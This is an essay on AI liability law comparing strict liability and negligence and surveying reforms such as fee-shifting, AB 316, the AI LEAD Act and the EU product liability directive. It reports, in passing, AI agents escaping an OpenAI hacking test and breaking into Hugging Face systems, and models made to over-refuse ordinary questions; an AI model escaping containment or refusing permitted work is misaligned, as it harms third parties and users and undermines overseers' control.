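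Awards this large would give plaintiffs ample reason to sue, but someone must first win the precedent that allows such awards. If a lawyer put the chance of persuading the courts at 1 percent, the $30 million fee would be worth $300,000 on average, so the first case would still need a donor.

One percent may be too high. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop that requirement. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in Weil's clinical-trial example they are 200 times. The Court also ruled in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe is outside it.

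Weil has some support in older cases. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraudulent property claim that cost the victim $19,000, partly because the scheme could have done far more harm. Still, Weil admits that courts didn't follow similar advice from the economists Polinsky and Shavell, who argued long ago that punitive damages should cover harm a defendant would otherwise escape paying for. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan.

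A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that testers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each whether the system could do it and whether it would. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum, since the testers may have missed some ways. The two sides' experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand. Weil replies that juries only have to be right on average, but their errors don't average out when awards approach the developer's whole worth. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, the right award is $900 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it 50% too low or 50% too high. The developer pays $450 billion in the first case and can pay only $1 trillion of the $1.35 trillion award in the second, an average of $725 billion.

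### Would strict liability make developers safer?

Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for dangerous AI work and defends negligence, with some changes. His main reason is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a user asks about the safe dose of a common medicine, a strictly liable developer pays whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, so it has reason to make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil would use subsidies to reward benefits that developers can't charge for. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about whether to allow that answer. Legislatures are also unlikely to subsidise individual answers.

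Weil's narrower rule, for abnormally dangerous work, avoids part of this objection, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which work it covers. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the rule would cover a model that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. Courts also hesitate to apply the rule to common activities, and dangerous models may become common.

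He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. One of his examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible disaster costing $200 billion, and three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Its cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's average cost under strict liability | Average cost to society |
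|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts the advanced regime pays $50 million and owes no damages, so it prefers this to the basic regime, and the risk falls by half.

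Contrary to Ramakrishnan's claim, negligence wouldn't also encourage the comprehensive regime on these figures, unless the developer feared bankruptcy for some reason beyond the money. With the advanced regime in place, the developer's expected liability is at most $25 million, so it won't spend another $150 million to remove that liability. If courts treated anything less than the comprehensive regime as negligent, the developer would go back to the basic one, because it would be liable under either cheaper regime and the basic one costs less overall. A regulator who could check the work in advance could require the comprehensive regime.

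Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts consider whether someone was careful, not whether they should have undertaken the activity at all. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil therefore expects courts to ask which precaution an AI developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, there may be no such precaution.

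Ramakrishnan replies that releasing something too dangerous can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself in court by claiming that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages. His reply is convincing if the developer knew that a serious danger remained, but weaker if nobody had recognised the danger, since a jury might decide that a careful company would also have released the model.

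### Proving what went wrong

Ramakrishnan's main proposed change, which he calls the "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. It could also define one as behaviour that violates people's clear expectations of safety or the developer's own specific intentions. An agent that left a test environment and broke into a stranger's computer would probably qualify under any of these definitions. The doctrine would also help plaintiffs who couldn't find an expert witness. Many independent testers used to work for the frontier developers, may still own shares in them, and need their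 permission to examine models.

Under the doctrine, a victim must still prove causation. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test and its model later injured somebody. The victim has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the results would have led the developer to delay the release. Weil thinks this will often be too difficult to prove because nobody can trace the behaviour through the model's inner workings, and he counts this difficulty as another reason for strict liability.

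Courts have been more flexible than that. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The doctors couldn't be sure that the extra dose caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to draw the same inference for victims of AI when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

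That inference is of little use if the victim can't tell which model did the damage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it. If the developer lets anyone download the model, a criminal can use a private copy and leave no such records. Liability can therefore reward a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court might treat that choice as careless, which would offset some of the advantage, but nothing offsets it under strict liability.

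### Tests that a developer may prefer not to run

A developer that tests a model for dangerous behaviour may find something it can fix, but it may also create a document showing that it knew about the danger. A plaintiff can use that document to prove carelessness and ask for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where a manufacturer can be better off not studying its product. Developers may also hesitate to publish what they find, now that LASST has used OpenAI's own report against it.

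Tort law gives AI companies a reason not to investigate whether their models could help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies, so outsiders depend on them to discover such dangers. Strict liability would make a record of carelessness less important, but a jury would probably still award higher damages if it learned that the company knew of a danger.

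Weil's punitive damages could make the problem worse. N would come largely from tests of what the model can do, so an alarming result might cost the developer billions of dollars. Ignorance is no excuse in principle, because Weil also counts risks that the developer should have known about. But if nobody ran a test, jurors would have to guess what it would have shown.

### Should tort law be at the centre?

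Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given tort law a supporting role. He argued that regulators know less about AI than the companies they regulate, and that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. A regulator can order companies to adopt established precautions, but the threat of paying for all the harm their models cause would push them to invent better ones. He also argued that a jury knows more than a regulator because it sees how the system failed.

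Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that the developers most likely to release a model are the ones that most underestimate its danger. Liability has little effect on a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. They also doubted that tort law could keep up with the technology. Weil agreed that judges might be too slow and wanted legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance. His proposal to put tort law at the centre of AI governance therefore depends more on new statutes than on test cases.

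He conceded other limits too. If a company publishes a powerful model and a rival hurries to catch up, someone harmed by the rival's haste can't realistically sue the first company. American courts may be unable to enforce judgments against developers abroad, and a private company may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model. He accepted that governments might need to regulate some of these risks directly.

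Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the article that Weil was answering, later moved closer to Weil's position and then away from it again. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that tort law was the better tool. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were emerging, and he now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that work before anyone is hurt.

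The July intrusion supports his change of mind. Weil is right that no regulator can write rules that make every future model safe. But regulators don't need a scientific breakthrough to require companies to isolate hacking tests and let an outsider inspect the isolation. An inspector can also act before an accident and doesn't need a plaintiff. Liability is still useful for precautions that the inspector hasn't thought of.

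### Insurers are limiting their exposure

To counter developers' overconfidence, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer would have to convince an insurer, which would have its own money at stake, that the model was safe enough. The developer would also pay for the risk through its premiums from the day it deployed the model.

He told AXRP that liability policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. That covers about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use. A $10 billion policy against the one-in-a-thousand catastrophe would cost the insurer $10 million on average, while the expected harm is $10 billion, so the premium would reflect about a thousandth of the danger. Punitive damages could fill the gap only if the policy covered them, and California doesn't allow insurance for punitive damages.

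Insurers have been reducing their cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to ordinary business liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers had asked for such clauses (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The same round of new forms included an exclusion for punitive damages (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

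By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that they were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". Her firm, Lathrop GPM, reports in *The AI Coverage Gap* that some insurers go further and refuse any claim involving the use or development of AI. According to Insurance News, this year's policy renewals should give the first real indication of how many businesses lose cover.

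These exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI, and to people injured by a business too small to pay without insurance. In 2024, it was not publicly known whether the frontier developers had any liability insurance. The insurers' retreat may also be temporary. Fenwick compares it with their response to cyberattacks, which they first excluded from general policies and then covered separately. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes insurers already testing policies for losses from chatbot errors. Those losses are small and frequent enough for insurers to learn what they cost, but nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes.

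Nuclear power had a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do. Governments can pay victims beyond what private insurance covers, but Tran warns that the worst AI disasters could exceed any single state's capacity. Weil opposes a cap for AI developers because it would leave the public to bear the largest losses. He accepts that a cap might make sense for nuclear plants, since engineers know how to run those safely.

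## What changes in law could get the rules made?

Legislatures can deal with a shortage of precedents by rewarding the plaintiff who goes first or by writing the rule into a statute so that nobody has to establish it in court. They can also stop courts from making the rule, as some federal proposals would.

### Make the losing developer pay both sides' lawyers

Under a fee-shifting law for AI claims, a developer that lost would pay the plaintiff's legal bill as well as her damages. Many civil rights and environmental plaintiffs can already recover their legal fees this way. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that gridlock in Washington lets firms like his act almost like "private attorneys general". Fee-shifting would give more firms a financial reason to take on that role.

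The woman in the test-case example has a 40 percent chance of winning $1 million, and her case costs $4 million. Under a fee-shifting rule that made the developer repay her costs if she won, a win would bring her side $5 million. The average value of her case would rise from $400,000 to $2 million, still only half its cost. She would break even with an 80 percent chance of winning, but the law would probably be fairly clear by then, so her case would do little to settle it. Fee-shifting helps most when people have clear rights and small losses.

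A judge could close the gap by awarding two and a quarter times the ordinary attorney's fee. California allows such increases, but the US Supreme Court's decision in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992) generally bars federal judges from awarding them, so Congress would have to allow them expressly. Congress would also have to let plaintiffs recover fees when their suits make the developer give in before judgment, or a late concession would still leave them with the bill.

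### Charge the people who benefit

In coordinated cases, judges already collect payments for the lawyers who did the common work. A statute could create similar payments for plaintiffs who win precedents. Suppose that after the first plaintiff won, each of the thousand later claimants had to pay her side $9,000 of the extra $50,000 they can each expect. Her side would collect $10 million, including her own $1 million, and the case would pay for itself on average. The later claimants would each keep $41,000 of the extra money, and they would owe nothing if she lost.

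| Rule | What a win brings the plaintiff's side | Average value at 40 percent odds | Average result after the $4 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own lawyers | $1 million | $0.4 million | Loss of $3.6 million |
| The losing developer repays her costs | $5 million | $2 million | Loss of $2 million |
| Each later claimant pays $9,000 | $10 million | $4 million | Break even |

Charging later claimants who benefited from a precedent would directly address the free-rider problem, but somebody has to decide who benefited. A later claimant's lawyer could argue that her client would have won without the precedent. Taking a flat percentage of every recovery from an AI developer would be simpler, though it would also charge people whom the ruling didn't help.

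Neither reform stops the developer from paying to avoid a judgment. In the original example it would pay up to $24.4 million. With fee-shifting it would pay up to $26 million, because it might also owe the first plaintiff's legal fees. Even if the later claimants gave her their entire $50 million gain, a trial would be worth only $16.4 million to her side after costs. Both sides would still do better to settle and save the $8 million a trial would cost them. But the prospect of payment would also attract more plaintiffs, and the developer can't settle with all of them.

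### Fixed sums for each violation

Statutory damages are a set amount that a plaintiff can collect without proving how much she lost. US copyright law sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The defendant pays them, and a lawyer can add up thousands of small claims without valuing each one.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much money this can put at stake. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He then allowed a class action, which in the end covered about 480,000 works. Statutory damages for that many works range from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work. If the authors' lawyers received an eighth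 of the settlement, they would get $187.5 million.

The parties settled about a year after the authors sued. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class action, but the settlement made that request pointless. The case left no binding precedent, so other judges are free to disagree with Alsup about both fair use and piracy. Later plaintiffs can still cite his ruling and the settlement's price per work, which is public, unlike Character.AI's payments.

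Fixed damages have produced more precedent in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 allows $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, for example when a company collects fingerprints without consent. Facebook settled one case for $650 million, but other defendants fought on, and their cases reached the Illinois Supreme Court. The court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that plaintiffs need no injury beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), it held that every scan is a new violation, which the restaurant chain said could cost it $17 billion. The next year, the legislature limited damages to one award per person. The Act reached thousands of employers, so some were bound to refuse to settle. A law aimed at a handful of frontier AI developers might produce only settlements, as in *Bartz*.

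Fixed sums would also do little about escaped agents, since each intrusion has few victims. A law firm that takes a third of the award and has a 40 percent chance of winning would need a possible award of $30 million to cover a case that costs $4 million. And in federal court, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) requires every plaintiff to show concrete harm, even if Congress has set a fixed sum for the violation.

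### Bounties for private enforcers

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government gets back. Private people filed 979 of these suits in the 2024 fiscal year. Many of the people who sue are employees with inside knowledge.

A bounty law for AI might set a $20 million penalty for testing a model's hacking ability without isolating it, and give a quarter to whoever proves the violation. An engineer with the test records could earn $5 million, and her case would probably cost much less than $4 million because she wouldn't need years of discovery to find out what happened. A bounty could therefore prompt lawsuits over reckless tests that happen to hurt nobody, which contingency-fee lawyers have no reason to bring.

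Bounties need a clear rule to enforce, though, and they reward easy cases more than useful ones. California's Proposition 65 gives private enforcers a quarter of the penalty when a business fails to warn about certain chemicals. They send thousands of notices a year, and many businesses have responded by putting warnings on almost everything. The federal model, the False Claims Act, also has a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that people who sue under it are exercising government power without a proper appointment, an argument appeals courts had previously rejected.

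### A public fund for test cases

Canada has tried two kinds of fund for lawsuits. The federally funded Court Challenges Program has paid for constitutional cases about language and equality rights. It was cancelled in 1992 and revived by a later government in 1994, then cancelled again in 2006 and revived by a later government in 2017. Ontario's Class Proceedings Fund depends less on who wins elections. It began with a $500,000 grant from a legal foundation, and it pays expenses such as expert witnesses in return for a tenth of any award or settlement, plus repayment of what it spent.

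Ontario's method would work for the chatbot cases, but a suit for an injunction over a reckless test produces no award to share. A fund paid for by a charge on frontier developers could cover such suits. If five companies each paid $4 million a year, the fund could bring five test cases a year and, with a 40 percent chance of winning each, expect to win two. It could choose cases with different facts and afford to lose some of them.

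The fund couldn't order its plaintiffs to refuse a settlement, but it could lend them the money and require repayment if they settled in secret, or prefer plaintiffs such as LASST that want the ruling themselves. Its directors would also strongly influence which AI harms reached the courts, as the Garland Fund influenced the NAACP's cases. The companies paying the charge would therefore have strong reason to lobby over who the directors were.

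### Limits on secret settlements

A ban on secrecy in lawsuits and settlements costs taxpayers almost nothing. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, forbids court orders and private agreements that conceal a "public hazard". A similar law for AI could require the parties to publish what went wrong, what the developer agreed to change and how much it paid. Lawyers for later victims would then know which failures to look for and what terms to ask for.

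Banning secret settlements might leave the first victim with less money. If a developer values her silence at $1 million, it can offer her that much less once the law bars it from buying that silence. Some families also want privacy for their own sake, which the law could protect by withholding their names. The most serious gap is that companies can settle before anyone sues, so the law would have to cover private agreements as well as court files.

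### California's ban on blaming the AI

Assembly Bill 316 already limits OpenAI's defence against LASST, and it applies to many other cases. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, so no plaintiff there now has to spend $4 million to get that defence rejected. The law firm Baker Botts notes that some developers had tried to use the defence, and says the case for the law is that the people and organisations behind an AI system must be held accountable if the system can't be.

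AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to a California Legislature analysis. But much of the evidence that an agent acted on its own would also help to show that nobody could have foreseen what it did, so an appeals court will probably have to draw the line between the two arguments. If AB 316 raised the woman's chance of winning from 40 to 45 percent, her case would still be worth only $450,000 to her.

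### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a much broader bill in September 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Plaintiffs could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises, or an unreasonably dangerous product. In the last case, a developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

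Several provisions answer questions that plaintiffs are now paying to litigate:

- The design of a system includes unexpected skills and behaviours, as well as the developer's choice of training data and its testing.
- A jury may infer a defect from the accident if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes weren't solely to blame.
- Breaking a safety statute makes the product defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. Obeying one helps the developer but doesn't clear it.
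- Victims can recover for financial loss and emotional distress, and can ask for their legal fees.
- A developer can't use its terms of service to waive these rights or dictate where a victim may sue.

Because the claim would be federal, one appeals court's interpretation would bind federal trial courts in several states, and one Supreme Court decision would settle a question nationwide. States could still pass stronger protections.

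The fee clause alone wouldn't make the woman's case worth bringing, but the bill might also make the case cheaper and stronger. Suppose the bill settled the product question in advance, which cut her costs to $1 million and raised her odds of winning to 60 percent. With fee-shifting, a win would bring her side $2 million, so her expected recovery would be $1.2 million, more than her costs, and she would sue. In this example, the lower cost matters more than who pays it.

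The bill would leave important questions open. Its test for a defective design applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution", but OpenAI had not sold the models that escaped during its July test, so a court would have to decide whether Hugging Face had a claim. Plaintiffs would usually have to describe a safer design, and it isn't clear whether that requirement also applies to the strict liability claim. The bill doesn't mention Section 230, and Congress can't remove a First Amendment defence by statute. The first cases under the Act would therefore still be test cases, though litigants would have fewer questions to pay to resolve.

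In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill's supporters argue that AI companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety, and that safety and innovation are compatible. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, pointed out in a statement published by the committee that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. One objection is that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterwards, which raises concerns about fairness and due process, according to National Law Review. The bill doesn't appear to have left committee by early December 2026.

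### Bills about rogue agents and catastrophes

The escaped agents prompted two more federal proposals. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the main federal anti-hacking law, which requires intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, says a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The "should have known" standard would matter a great deal to a plaintiff like LASST, which currently has to prove knowledge or wilful blindness. OpenAI would also find it hard to deny knowing that its model could hack, because it was testing the model's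 hacking ability at the time.

In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article Weil, who now teaches at the University of Houston, made the supporters' main argument, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

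The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for the largest disasters. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage. A developer that let anyone download its model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The Institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few laboratories control the evidence.

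That is a fair point, but these thresholds are met only when the developer is most likely to run out of money. The July intrusion would have fallen far below them, so the bill would not have helped Hugging Face. A second model bill, on product liability, would cover more ordinary injuries. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its AI model and give courts a list of factors for judging defects, including mechanisms for human control (Future of Life Institute (2026)). The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has suggested a narrower rule to Congress that would either make developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly released models or impose a duty to keep models secure. This would help where negligence law is weakest, because a thief's crime may otherwise relieve the developer of liability.

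### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has already passed a general rule, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law and treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each member state must write the directive into its own law. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

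The directive makes the last two easier to prove. Suppose a mother in Lyon believes that a chatbot caused her son's death. She first gives the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as his conversations with the chatbot. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, as far as is necessary and proportionate. To protect trade secrets, it can restrict who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or allow redactions, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. This is a considerable change, because litigants in much of Europe have little of the discovery that American plaintiffs routinely get.

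The court must presume that the product is defective in any of three situations:

- The developer refuses to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the mother proves a defect, and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. These presumptions shift the burden of explaining the model's behaviour to the developer, who can rebut all of them. The malfunction rule resembles the doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt.

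Developers pay the damages, but in most European countries the loser also pays at least part of the winner's legal bill, so a plaintiff risks more by suing there than in the United States. Approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions, which gives victims a litigant that expects to bring more cases. A national court can also ask the EU's Court of Justice what the directive means, and the answer guides courts in all 27 member states, though the parties can settle before the Court answers.

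The directive protects only people, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A European company in Hugging Face's position could not use it, and someone harmed by open-source software released outside any commercial activity could not either. A developer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict that defence. Because AI companies regularly discover new behaviour after release, the defence could defeat many claims about AI.

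A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. Industry groups and several governments argued that the product directive and the EU's AI Act were enough. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that companies would instead face differing national rules. In Europe, a business attacked by an AI agent still has to rely on national fault law.

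### Safety laws as a measure of reasonable care

State safety laws could give juries a clearer standard for judging a developer. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Suppose a company's plan promises to isolate every test of hacking ability, and an agent then escapes from a test that was connected to the internet. The victim can argue that the company broke both its own promise and the statute. California courts presume negligence if a defendant breaks a law meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. An independent audit could also help juries by recording what the company knew and was told to fix.

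Nobody has to win a precedent to get this standard, and the developer pays to write the plan. But the developer also chooses the wording, and if breaking a promise becomes expensive, its lawyers will prefer vague promises, such as "appropriate" isolation. A legislature can counter this by setting minimum standards. Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte have proposed a national version, the Great American AI Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The act would also require developers to publish and follow safety plans and submit to outside audits.

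### Shields and preemption

The same draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law. Since tort law is state law, preemption can end a lawsuit before a court considers whether the developer was careless.

The wording of a federal ban on state AI regulation can determine whether it also blocks lawsuits. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "regulating" AI. A Senate Commerce Committee document warned that the ban would also have blocked wrongful-death suits, because courts treat product liability and other common-law claims as a kind of regulation. This fear was realistic, because in *Cipollone* the Supreme Court had read a ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising to cover some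 tort claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI ban.

Supporters of preemption say that developers can't build one model to satisfy fifty sets of rules. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, makes this case in a draft statute he wrote. He objects most to state rules on how companies design, train and release models, because he thinks these rules burden startups and fragment safety practices. But he would preserve common law and consumer protection. That compromise would protect most existing lawsuits, though a developer might still argue that a ruling on how to test a model regulates its development and is therefore preempted.

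A liability shield leaves state law in place but exempts certain defendants. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect AI developers from liability for errors their products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them. According to Congress.wiki, a developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and keep them up to date, and would lose its immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that the shield is much narrower than the ten-year ban because it covers only use by licensed professionals and has conditions. The argument for the shield is that a doctor who knows a tool's limits is better placed than its maker to protect the patient. But it would keep courts from ruling on whether a merely careless developer owes that patient anything.

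A law that shields companies from lawsuits can also create another way to pay victims. A 1986 law sends most American vaccine-injury claims to a no-fault programme, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. Families can get money without proving the vaccine was defective, and manufacturers keep making vaccines. The programme works because injuries are rare and officials know roughly what they cost. Neither is true of AI.

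The White House has argued both for limiting developers' liability and for relying on it. Its March 2026 framework asked Congress not to make developers pay when a third party misuses their tools, and to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits (The Fulcrum). By the autumn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that safety depends on creators being "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party.

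Some Senate drafts would create a federal duty of care for AI developers but override state rules. The Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March, would impose such a duty and preempt certain state rules, though its exceptions may leave states considerable room, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft with a duty of care, which would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care would answer one of the hardest questions in the present cases, but the trade is bad for victims if only the government can enforce the duty.

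| Measure | Effect on lawsuits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 1 |
| EU product liability directive | Makes defects in software easier to prove | Applies to products marketed after December 9 |
| AI LEAD Act | Creates a federal product liability claim | Introduced in 2025, not law |
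| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes careless developers liable for hacking by agents | Introduced in autumn 2026, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Makes developers liable for harm by agents, even without carelessness | Discussion draft |
| RISE Act | Shields developers when professionals use their products | Introduced in 2025, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Suspends state AI laws for three years | Discussion draft; its sponsors have introduced the audit rules separately |
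| Trump America AI Act | Adds a duty of care and overrides some state rules | Discussion draft |

Every federal bill in the table will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
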